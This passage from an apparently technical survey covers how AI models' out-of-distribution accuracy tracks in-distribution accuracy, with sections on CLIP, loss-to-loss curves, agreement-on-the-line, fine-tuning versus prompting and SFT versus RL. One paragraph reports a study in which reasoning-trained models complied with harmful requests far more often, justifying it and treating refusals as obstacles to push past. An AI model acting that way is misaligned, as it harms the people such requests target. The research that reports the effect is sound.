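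Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, was one exception to this linear trend. The task is to spot tumours, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Results on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise also did not follow the trend, and some text tasks give curved patterns. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that when the data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, models with higher ID accuracy can even have lower OOD accuracy.

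### Why models line up

Miller and colleagues offered a deliberately simple account. Suppose that there are two classes, y = +1 and y = -1, and that each example has d features, which scatter around a mean of μ or -μ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy depends on how far apart the classes lie in the direction of θ, relative to the noise:

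Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now let the new data have mean αμ + βΔ and noise γσ. The number α strengthens or weakens the original signal, γ changes the amount of noise, and β pushes the mean in a random direction Δ. Substituting these gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖.

The first term is a line with the same slope, α/γ, for every classifier. The second term scatters classifiers around the line, but this scatter shrinks roughly as 1/√d because, with many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of it. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that scores 80% on the old data should score about 72% on the new data, and one that scores 95% should score about 88%.

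The account also predicts when the line should fail. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose Δ to hurt some of them more than others. Pretraining data that contain information about Δ can lift a model above the line. And if the noise changes in shape as well as amount, the slope is no longer the same for every classifier. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction by giving the added noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so that it varied together across pixels as the images do. The r² rose from 0.44 with plain noise to 0.93, as the account predicted, even though real images are not two Gaussian clouds.

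Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, began with the observation that real classifiers make many of the same mistakes. For every pair among 66 ImageNet models, they measured how often the less accurate model was right about an image and the more accurate one was wrong. This happened on less than 9% of images for every pair, and on less than 5% for 76% of pairs. If models with accuracies of 60% and 70% made their mistakes independently, it would happen on 18% of images.

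Similar predictions keep models near a line only if the shift is moderate. Suppose a more accurate model always got right every image that a less accurate one did. If three models scored 60%, 70% and 80%, the second would get right everything the first did plus another tenth of the images, and the third would add another tenth. Each model's accuracy on new data would then depend on how common these groups of images were there. If both added groups grew or shrank by similar factors, the three models would stay near a line. But if the first added group grew to 40% of the data, the second disappeared and the original 60% fell to 50%, the models would score 50%, 90% and 90%, which is far from a line.

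Mania and Sra could not say why models are so similar, but named training data and model type as possible causes. Their account suggests that, to leave the line, a model would have to get right the kinds of examples that other models miss, and those examples would have to be common in the new data. Training on different data is an obvious way for that to happen.

### CLIP's robustness

Pretraining on other data moves models off the line on some tasks but not others. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and for satellite images, and these models scored higher than models trained from scratch but fell on the same line. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the pretrained models formed a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with cameras in new places but not with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

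CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, showed a much larger effect. It was trained on 400 million captioned images and can classify images zero-shot, by comparing each image with the names of the possible classes. Across seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models cut the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the new images by up to 75%. They had much higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet.

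CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of language in training, they recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet images and trained one set of models on the captions and another on the usual class labels for the same images. The caption-trained models stayed roughly on the ImageNet line. The number of images could not be the cause either, because earlier work had found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the source of the images explained almost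 all of CLIP's advantage. Language helped only indirectly, by letting developers train on diverse images that nobody had sorted into classes.

Shi and colleagues dispute how much of the advantage reflects robustness, because CLIP-style models are not trained on ImageNet and using it as their ID test inflates their effective robustness. With ImageNet as the only ID test, their CLIP-style models trained on LAION, a large public set of captioned web images, had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points over four OOD tests. When they also controlled for accuracy on held-out LAION images, the average was 0.0. For models trained on YFCC, the average fell from 2.6 points to 0.8.

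Using accuracy on both ID tests also improved predictions. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation among models that included the LAION ones, while accuracy on both tests explained 98%. For publicly released CLIP-style models trained on LAION, the correction reduced average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3, but 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

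The correction also requires knowing a model's training data. OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private, so Shi and colleagues tested other models of the same type. Their result casts doubt on whether the 75% figure shows a special kind of robustness, though they did not remeasure it directly. CLIP's accuracy on the new images is still high, but the more likely explanation is that web pretraining makes a wider range of images familiar. That is useful, but it is not the same as handling unfamiliar images well.

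### Loss curves for language models

A language model's loss on a text is the average of -log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure the loss on the correct answer alone. This loss often falls smoothly while accuracy is still at chance.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections of text and code and found that a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used this relation to study what controls the transfer from familiar to new data. They describe it with a shifted power law:

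L_y = K · (L_x - E_x)^κ + E_y.

Here L_x is a model's loss on dataset x, usually general web text, and L_y is the same model's loss on dataset y, such as a set of exam questions. E_x and E_y estimate the loss that a model of unlimited size, trained on unlimited text from the same pretraining source, would still have on x and y. L_x - E_x is the part of the loss on x that scale could still remove.

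K and κ describe how progress on x carries over to y. If κ is 1, the relation is a straight line, and L_y falls K times as much as L_x. If κ is above 1, further progress on x brings less and less progress on y, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw when they trained models on ordinary English text and tested them on computer code. If κ is below 1, later progress on x brings more progress on y than earlier progress did, as on many of their question-answering tasks.

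Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted each curve in two stages, using 200 to 800 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. First they fitted the loss on each dataset as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β.

A, B, α and β are fitted constants. As N and D grow without limit, every term except E goes to zero, so the fitted values of E are the floors. In the second stage, they held these floors fixed and fitted K and κ.

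The starting point was a Llama-style Transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages. They then changed one factor at a time, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. They also used models that others had released, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints. The table gives the area between the old and new curves. Loss is measured in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.

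| Factor changed | What varied | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4 or The Pile | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Llama or Mamba, which is not a Transformer | 0.02 |
| Model size | About 60 to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule and weight decay | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | Two ways of splitting text | 0.01 |

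Changing the pretraining data moved the curve about ten times as far as any other change. The effect also appears in individual models. Each model in the next table has about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. "General text" is the average loss on five web collections, and "test tasks" is the average on five sets of questions, including MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations to complete).

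| Pretraining data | Design | General text | Test tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 have the same loss on general text, but their losses on the test tasks differ by 0.74. Switching from Llama to Mamba with the same data changes the test loss by at most 0.16. Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from MMLU, and C4 is slightly better on HellaSwag, so the best pretraining data depend on the new data.

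### Scale moves a model along its curve

In these experiments, the pretraining data determines the curve that relates loss on general text to loss on a new task, and scaling moves a model along that curve. Suppose that K and κ are both 1 and that pretraining collections P and Q both give a floor of 2 on general text, but on some new task P gives a floor of 3 and Q a floor of 3.5. At a loss of 3 on general text, a model trained on P would have a loss of 4 on the new task, and a model trained on Q would have 4.5. The Q model would match the P model on the new task if it were enlarged until its loss on general text fell to 2.5, but no amount of scaling with Q would bring its loss on that task below 3.5.

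Larger models therefore do better on new data, which supports the first of the three claims about size. They do no better than their loss on familiar data predicts, which counts against the third claim, that size raises effective robustness. A change of curve could also help explain RoBERTa's advantage over BERT. The floors also matter in practice. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that, even with two similar-looking web collections, training a model on one gave it a higher floor on the other than training it on that other collection.

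Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only small models themselves. The released models they also studied had up to 20 billion parameters and fit the same general pattern, but those results did not come from a controlled experiment on size. Some released models departed from the expected curves, possibly because they used the same weights to read and predict tokens. The comparison leaves out runs with Adam, a common optimizer, because they mostly failed to converge.

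Shi and colleagues' objection about CLIP also applies here. The main plots use loss on FineWeb-Edu as the measure of familiar data, even for models trained on something else. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the analysis with C4 instead and still found that pretraining data changed the curve, but they did not control for loss on both collections at once. The experiments therefore show that pretraining data changes the relation between two losses, but not that one collection makes models better at handling unfamiliar text in general.

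Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, switched a model's data partway through a training run and compared its benchmark scores with its loss on held-out training text. The relation between scores and loss changed abruptly at the switch, but it stayed steady when they instead measured loss on text that other models had written around the concepts in the benchmarks. A developer who changes the data mix therefore cannot rely on the old relation between training loss and performance elsewhere.

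### Different pretraining, one line

One result seems to contradict all this: in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024), models with different pretraining data all fell on the same line for each shift. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven OPT, GPT and Llama models, with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, on SQuAD and tested them on the rebuilt question sets from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon. They also trained models on MNLI and tested them on other sets of sentence pairs.

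The result agrees with the other evidence on size, since models that differed more than fiftyfold in parameters fell on the same line. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the pretraining collections were too alike, since they were different mixtures of books, news, web pages and Reddit posts. There were also fewer than eleven distinct collections, because two of the models, Alpaca and Vicuna, are further-trained versions of Llama 2.

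How the models were adapted may also matter. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples, which could have erased differences left by pretraining. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning and measured loss, which can differ between models even when they give the same answers. The two experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. They show that different pretraining data can change the relation between familiar and new data but do not always do so.

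### Estimating the line without labels

Fitting a line normally requires labelled OOD data, which developers often lack. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead used agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. When the OOD accuracy of neural networks followed a line, the agreement between pairs of them followed nearly the same line. When accuracy did not follow a line, as on the tumour images, neither did agreement.

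To use this, a developer measures how often pairs of models agree on familiar data and on new data, then fits a line to the results. If the fit is tight, its slope and constant convert a model's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line was

Φ⁻¹(OOD) = 0.972 · Φ⁻¹(ID) - 0.274.

For a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, this gives about 65%, while the line fitted with labels gives about 63%. Where agreement formed a line, Baek and colleagues had an average error of no more than 2 points. Real lines have a constant, here -0.274, that the simple Gaussian account does not reproduce.

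Pretrained models make the method harder to apply. Several copies of one model, each fine-tuned briefly, tend to agree too often on new data, even when they are wrong. Saxena and colleagues remedied this by starting each copy with different random weights in its final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer. The average relative error on the Amazon questions was then 6.3%, compared with 10.3% when the copies differed only in the order of their training examples and 16.2% when they trained on different subsets. The method did not work reliably for pretrained models used zero-shot.

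Agreement between models also cannot reveal a change in the labelling standard. If users of a second forum judged the same quarrels differently, the models would be less accurate there but would agree with each other just as often.

### What counts as new to a model trained on the web

All these measurements require deciding which data are familiar. For a model trained only on CIFAR-10, the choice is easy. For pretrained models, Miller and colleagues still called the fine-tuning data "in-distribution" (ID), but noted that pretraining changes what the term means. A zero-shot model has no fine-tuning data, so researchers choose its ID test set by convention.

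They showed the effect of this by testing ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without training them on either. The models' accuracies fell on a new line, closer to the line of equal accuracy on the two sets but still below it. Part of the usual drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10. The rest of the drop suggests that the CIFAR-10.2 images are harder for current models, though people do about equally well on both sets.

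A text test set can be partly new and partly familiar to a model. Saxena and colleagues studied models whose pretraining mixtures included a large collection of Reddit posts. For these models, the Reddit questions are OOD relative to the Wikipedia questions used in fine-tuning, but Reddit's style and topics are familiar. The crowdworkers' questions and answers may still be new. A small drop in performance on such a test is therefore weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar text.

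Contamination is a narrower problem, in which the pretraining data contain the test examples or close copies of them. Its effect on measured robustness depends on which test set leaked. Copies of the ID test raise ID accuracy, and so raise the OOD accuracy that the line predicts, which makes a model look less robust. Copies of the OOD test make it look more robust, because they raise its OOD accuracy without changing the prediction. Suppose a model would otherwise get 70% of an OOD test right, but has memorised the answers to a random tenth of it. It will score 73%, and the extra 3 points will look like effective robustness.

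Test images can still resemble a model's training data after duplicates are removed. CLIP's developers searched its training data for near-duplicates of images from 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and they estimated that the overlap changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points on only seven of the datasets. But CLIP scored 88% on handwritten digits, worse than a simple statistical model working directly from the pixels, and its training data contained almost no images like them. Its strong results on other datasets may be due in good part to training on images that were similar to the test images but not copies of them.

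Developers often keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check for either kind of overlap. This affects tests built from a public advice forum, since the pretraining data may include both a post and the commenters' verdict on it. Using disputes posted after the developers collected their data would rule out memorised verdicts, but many of these disputes would still resemble old ones. To test a model on unfamiliar cases, researchers would also need to measure how closely each new case resembles the training data.

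## Fine-tuning compared with prompting

The method of adapting a pretrained model to a task can also move it off the usual trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On question answering, prompted models score higher on out-of-distribution data than fine-tuned models with the same in-distribution scores. Researchers often fine-tune small models and prompt the largest ones, so this difference is easy to mistake for an effect of size.

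### A test of 350 question-answering models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the ID dataset and supplied all the training examples. The 15 OOD datasets were the four rebuilt question sets of Miller and colleagues and 11 others, including school exams, film plots, medical articles and Jeopardy! clues. For the baseline, Awadalla and colleagues fitted a line to the fully fine-tuned models' F1 scores on SQuAD and their average F1 scores on the OOD datasets.

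The fully fine-tuned models had a new output layer, called a span-prediction head, that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. The models' architecture made no difference to effective robustness. Their size made little difference, but that test covered only BERT and GPT-2, whose largest models have under 2 billion parameters.

Prompted models were well above the line, both zero-shot and with one or four worked examples. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of existing or added weights, was about as robust as fine-tuning all the weights. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods meant to increase robustness, had no noticeable effect on it.

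One kind of fine-tuning, called prompt fine-tuning, did help. It adds no new output layer, so the model learns to write out the answer with the weights it already has. After training on a few examples, models fine-tuned this way were above the line, while those with a span-prediction head stayed close to it. But the effective robustness of the GPT models fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

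Effective robustness can fall even as OOD accuracy rises. For example, a model might score 60% on ID data and 58% on OOD data after 16 examples, then 80% and 70% after 1,024. The illustrative line used earlier, logit β(x) = logit(x) - 0.6, predicts OOD scores of 45.2% and 68.7%, so effective robustness falls from 12.8 points to 1.3 while OOD accuracy rises by 12 points.

The best fine-tuned model and the best few-shot prompted model did about equally well on the 15 new datasets, but the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. Prompting therefore gave higher effective robustness without higher OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning is clearly better when users ask questions like those in the training data, but the labelled examples may help very little if the questions differ from that data.

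The prompted models' smaller gap is also not clear evidence of robustness. As with CLIP, a zero-shot model has not been trained on the supposed ID data, so its gap may be smaller only because it has no special advantage on SQuAD to lose.

The pattern had exceptions. As in the study by Miller and colleagues, models lost almost nothing on the new Wikipedia questions. On SearchQA, which pairs Jeopardy! clues with search results, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT were the only prompted models that kept an advantage. Truncation may have contributed, because the few-shot runs cut each test passage to 200 tokens, which could have removed the answer from longer passages.

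### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for how fine-tuning can do harm. It divides a network into a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of useful numbers, and a head, the last layer, which turns those numbers into an answer. Pretraining supplies the extractor, but the head usually starts with random weights.

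Their theorem concerns a two-layer linear model,

f(x) = vᵀBx,

where B extracts k features from the input and v is the head. It assumes that the correct answers follow the same form, with ideal weights v\* and B\*, and that the pretrained extractor B₀ is within a small distance ε of B\*. The training inputs cover only some of the possible directions in the input space, and the new data include others.

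Every update to B is built from the training inputs, so features change only along the directions those inputs cover, while the head adapts to the changed features. In an example with two inputs and one feature, the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, B₀ = (1, 1). In the training data, x₂ is always zero. If the head weight v starts at zero and both parts train together, they settle at about v = 0.79 and B = (1.27, 1). The model then weights x₁ correctly, since 0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1, but gives x₂ a weight of 0.79 instead of 1. If only the head trains, v goes to 1 and the model weights both inputs correctly.

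The general result is a lower bound on the squared error on new data, L_OOD:

√L_OOD ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² - ε ].

Here σ measures how much the new data vary in their least varied direction, θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data, and w\* is the ideal model's overall weights. The important quantity, φ, measures how far the head's starting weights are from the ideal ones. When φ is large and the pretrained features are good, the fine-tuned model must make errors on new data. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid these errors.

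The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to train the head alone first and then the whole network. The head then starts the second stage close to where it needs to be, and the features have little reason to move. Kumar and colleagues tested this on images, with six ID datasets and ten OOD ones:

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training all layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
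| Training the last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the last layer alone beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD datasets. The exceptions were the two that closely replicate their ID dataset, where the theory predicts little harm from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also did better when the pretrained features were worse. Choosing the stopping point by OOD accuracy, which a developer normally couldn't do, raised full fine-tuning only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone.

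Direct measurements of the features agree with the theory, though the effect is less dramatic. On one set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. Training the last layer before full fine-tuning reduced both averages to about 0.001.

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in a language model. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa on short film reviews, its accuracy on the task rose, but its features became a worse guide to general properties of a text, such as length. They then used the features to detect text from another source. A detector set to accept 95% of familiar text wrongly accepted 29.9% of the text from the other source when it used the pretrained features and 81.0%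 when it used the fine-tuned ones. Training the last layer first lowered the fine-tuned rate only to 60.3%. Fine-tuning did help the detector recognise new categories within a familiar task, where its error rate fell from 70.7% to 33.9%. These figures measure how well a model recognises unfamiliar text, so they are only indirect evidence about its accuracy on such text.

The feature-distortion theory fits some of the question-answering results better than others. Prompt fine-tuning was more robust than fine-tuning with a span-prediction head, as the theory would predict, because a span-prediction head starts from random weights and prompt fine-tuning needs no new head. It is less obvious why parameter-efficient methods didn't help, since they leave most of the pretrained weights unchanged. Perhaps training a few weights can distort the features as much as training many, but Awadalla and colleagues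 did not test this.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers of current assistants continue training the pretrained model to write better answers, and rarely add a new head. They use either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers it is given, or reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that handles both text and images.

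One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the OOD test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to navigate a city. Training used compass directions, and the OOD test used "left" and "right". Each prompt stated which rule applied.

| OOD test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
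|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that a fall like the one from 80.8% to 1.3% can have a narrower cause than the loss of an ability. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, always with the same instructions. When new Sokoban instructions replaced move names such as "up" and "down" with numbers, the Qwen model's success rate fell from 98% to zero. They then gave it the new instructions but scored its answers by the old ones, and it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training.

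Varying the names of the moves during training raised success with numbers to 89%, and adding worked reasoning to the training answers raised it to 98%, compared with 69% for reinforcement learning. On a larger grid with two boxes, the combination scored 40% and reinforcement learning 10%. Reinforcement learning still did better in only one comparison, the five-card game with the Llama model. But varying the names also makes the test less different from training, because the model has already seen many names for each move. The worked reasoning also came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

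The disagreement extends to more realistic training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model only on mathematics and tested it on other tasks. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, the base model averaged 45.7. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 53.2, while two versions of supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 29.0 and 21.1. Among more than 20 publicly released models, those trained by reinforcement learning also transferred their gains in mathematics to other tasks more consistently.

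Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, started from the same base model and got a similar result after one pass through about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. When they trained for longer, scores in other fields often fell at first, then recovered and passed the base model's. After eight passes, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics had raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%, on programming from 37.5% to 55.1%, and on following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%.

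Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 59.9% on the science questions after eight passes over 2,500 problems, and 46.8% after one pass over 20,000. Training on short solutions of uneven quality lowered the score to 38.4%, below the base model's. Model size also mattered. After identical training, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test.

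Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same problems with the same number of updates, and supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. They do not conclude that supervised fine-tuning is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computing power. Scores also depend on how a test is run. On HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, Huan and colleagues measured the base model at 35.7 and Ren and colleagues measured it at 54.7, before either group had trained it.

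Training on long worked solutions improved models' reasoning but also made them comply with harmful requests much more often. After this training, 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses contained some justification for complying, such as an educational purpose, compared with 6.3% for the base model and 31.0% after training on the same problems with the exploratory reasoning removed. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist past obstacles and now treated its own refusals as obstacles. Nothing in the training data concerned harm, so good results on one kind of new data don't guarantee good results on another.

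A possible explanation for the varied results is how far training moves a model from its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then measured how much it lost on unrelated tests. At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities much better. The best predictor of the loss was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π,

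KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)],

summed over possible answers y and averaged over inputs x from the new task. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. A curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment on images of digits. The size of the change in the weights was a less consistent predictor, which may be relevant to the disappointing results of parameter-efficient training.

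Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because the model learns from answers it already gives with some probability. Supervised fine-tuning can move it toward answers it would hardly ever give. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the original model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers may therefore matter more than the choice of method, which would also help explain why Lin and Ren and their colleagues got good results from supervised fine-tuning.

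None of these experiments fits a baseline relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, so they measure changes in OOD accuracy but not effective robustness. The models they test are also much smaller than the largest current ones.

### Separating size from method of use

A large model can often do a task from a prompt alone, while a small one usually needs fine-tuning. If prompting raises effective robustness, larger models will look more robust partly because people prompt them more often. Awadalla and colleagues' question-answering study is open to this problem because they only prompted the 175-billion-parameter OPT model and tested the effect of size only among small fine-tuned models. They did find that GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, each with more than a billion parameters, kept more effective robustness after few-shot prompt fine-tuning than smaller models did, but they could not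 tell whether size or architecture was responsible.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that most earlier comparisons set large prompted models against much smaller fine-tuned ones, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters against RoBERTa with 350 million. They compared both methods on the same OPT models with the same number of examples. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test was HANS, which researchers designed to catch models that rely on words shared by the two sentences, so its distribution shift is not a natural one.

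The table shows how many points higher OOD accuracy is after 16 examples from RTE than it is for the prompted model with 1.3 billion parameters. RTE is a small dataset for this task. The values come from the differences Mosbach and colleagues report between pairs of models, so they are accurate only to about a point.

| Parameters | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0 | +2 |
| 6.7 billion | 0 | +12 |
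| 13 billion | +3 | +14 |
| 30 billion | +10 | +9 |

At equal size, fine-tuned models did as well as prompted ones or better, although the largest prompted model scored 8 points higher than the smallest fine-tuned one. Size helped both methods, but prompting needed a larger model before it worked. More training data also raised the out-of-distribution accuracy of the larger fine-tuned models, while the smallest improved only on in-distribution data.

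A test on artificial languages produced a different result for model size. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters strings of symbols that followed an invented grammar, which no model could have seen in pretraining. They then checked whether the models assigned higher probability to correct new strings than to slightly altered ones. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting on the same language, and the two methods were equally good on related languages. Larger models did better when prompted, but size made no difference after fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues also criticise Awadalla and colleagues for fine-tuning for only two to five passes through the data. That was enough to put the fine-tuned models far ahead on SQuAD, but longer training might have changed their OOD scores.

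Prompting can still have an advantage when the amount of data is equal. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models new information in a prompt with fine-tuning them on it, and found that models often drew more flexible inferences from information in the prompt. Fine-tuning improved when the training data included inferences the model had made from a prompt.

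The matched comparisons make it unlikely that prompting is always more accurate on new data, but they do not refute the finding on effective robustness, which also depends on in-distribution accuracy. Researchers would have to prompt and fine-tune the same models at every size, and test them under natural distribution shifts, to determine how much of the apparent benefit comes from size.

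## The apparent ceiling on effective robustness

Models with high effective robustness have mostly had moderate accuracy, and their advantage tends to shrink or vanish as they become more accurate. Three different limits could produce this apparent ceiling. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the space above the baseline necessarily narrows as accuracy rises. Fine-tuning may also destroy an advantage that pretraining supplied, though better methods could change this. Finally, if some test labels are wrong, or people disagree about them, even a perfect model will score below 100%.

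### How much room the line leaves

Suppose a model does exactly as well on OOD data as on ID data. Its effective robustness is then x - β(x), where x is its ID accuracy. The illustrative line used earlier, logit β(x) = logit(x) - 0.6, multiplies the odds by k = e^(-0.6), or about 0.55, so

β(x) = kx / (1 - x + kx)

and the room above the line is

x - β(x) = (1 - k) · x(1 - x) / (1 - x + kx).

The gap between the line and equal accuracy shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%, because of the factor 1 - x. Near 100%, the gap is only about 0.8 times the model's ID error rate. Measured in logits, however, the gap is 0.6 at every accuracy.

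Real lines often have a slope other than 1. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted

logit β(x) = 0.9225 · logit(x) - 0.4896.

The table compares the room above the two lines.

| ID accuracy | Illustrative line, points | Illustrative line, logits | ImageNetV2 line, points | ImageNetV2 line, logits |
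|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.3 | 0.60 | 11.2 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 0.60 | 7.7 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 0.60 | 4.7 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.85 |

With a slope below 1, the room still shrinks in percentage points, but more slowly, and it grows in logits. With a slope above 1, the fitted line eventually meets the line of equal accuracy. If the slope were 1.2 and the constant -0.6, the lines would meet at an ID accuracy of about 95%. A more accurate model could then have higher OOD accuracy than ID accuracy without any effective robustness.

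OOD accuracy can exceed ID accuracy if the OOD test is easier, so equal accuracy is not a hard limit. For example, zero-shot CLIP scores about 77% on ImageNet and 89% on ImageNet-R, which covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes. But the absolute limit on effective robustness, 1 - β(x), also shrinks as ID accuracy rises. On the illustrative line, it falls from 31.3 points at 80% ID accuracy to 1.8 points at 99%.

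Effective robustness can therefore fall at high accuracy without the model becoming less robust. If a model stays 0.3 logits above the illustrative line as it improves, its effective robustness is 6.1 points at 80% ID accuracy, 2.1 at 95% and 0.5 at 99%. But its odds of making an error on new data are always about 26% lower than the line predicts.

A fairer measure for comparing models of different accuracy is the logit residual,

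r(f) = logit(acc_OOD(f)) - logit(β(acc_ID(f))).

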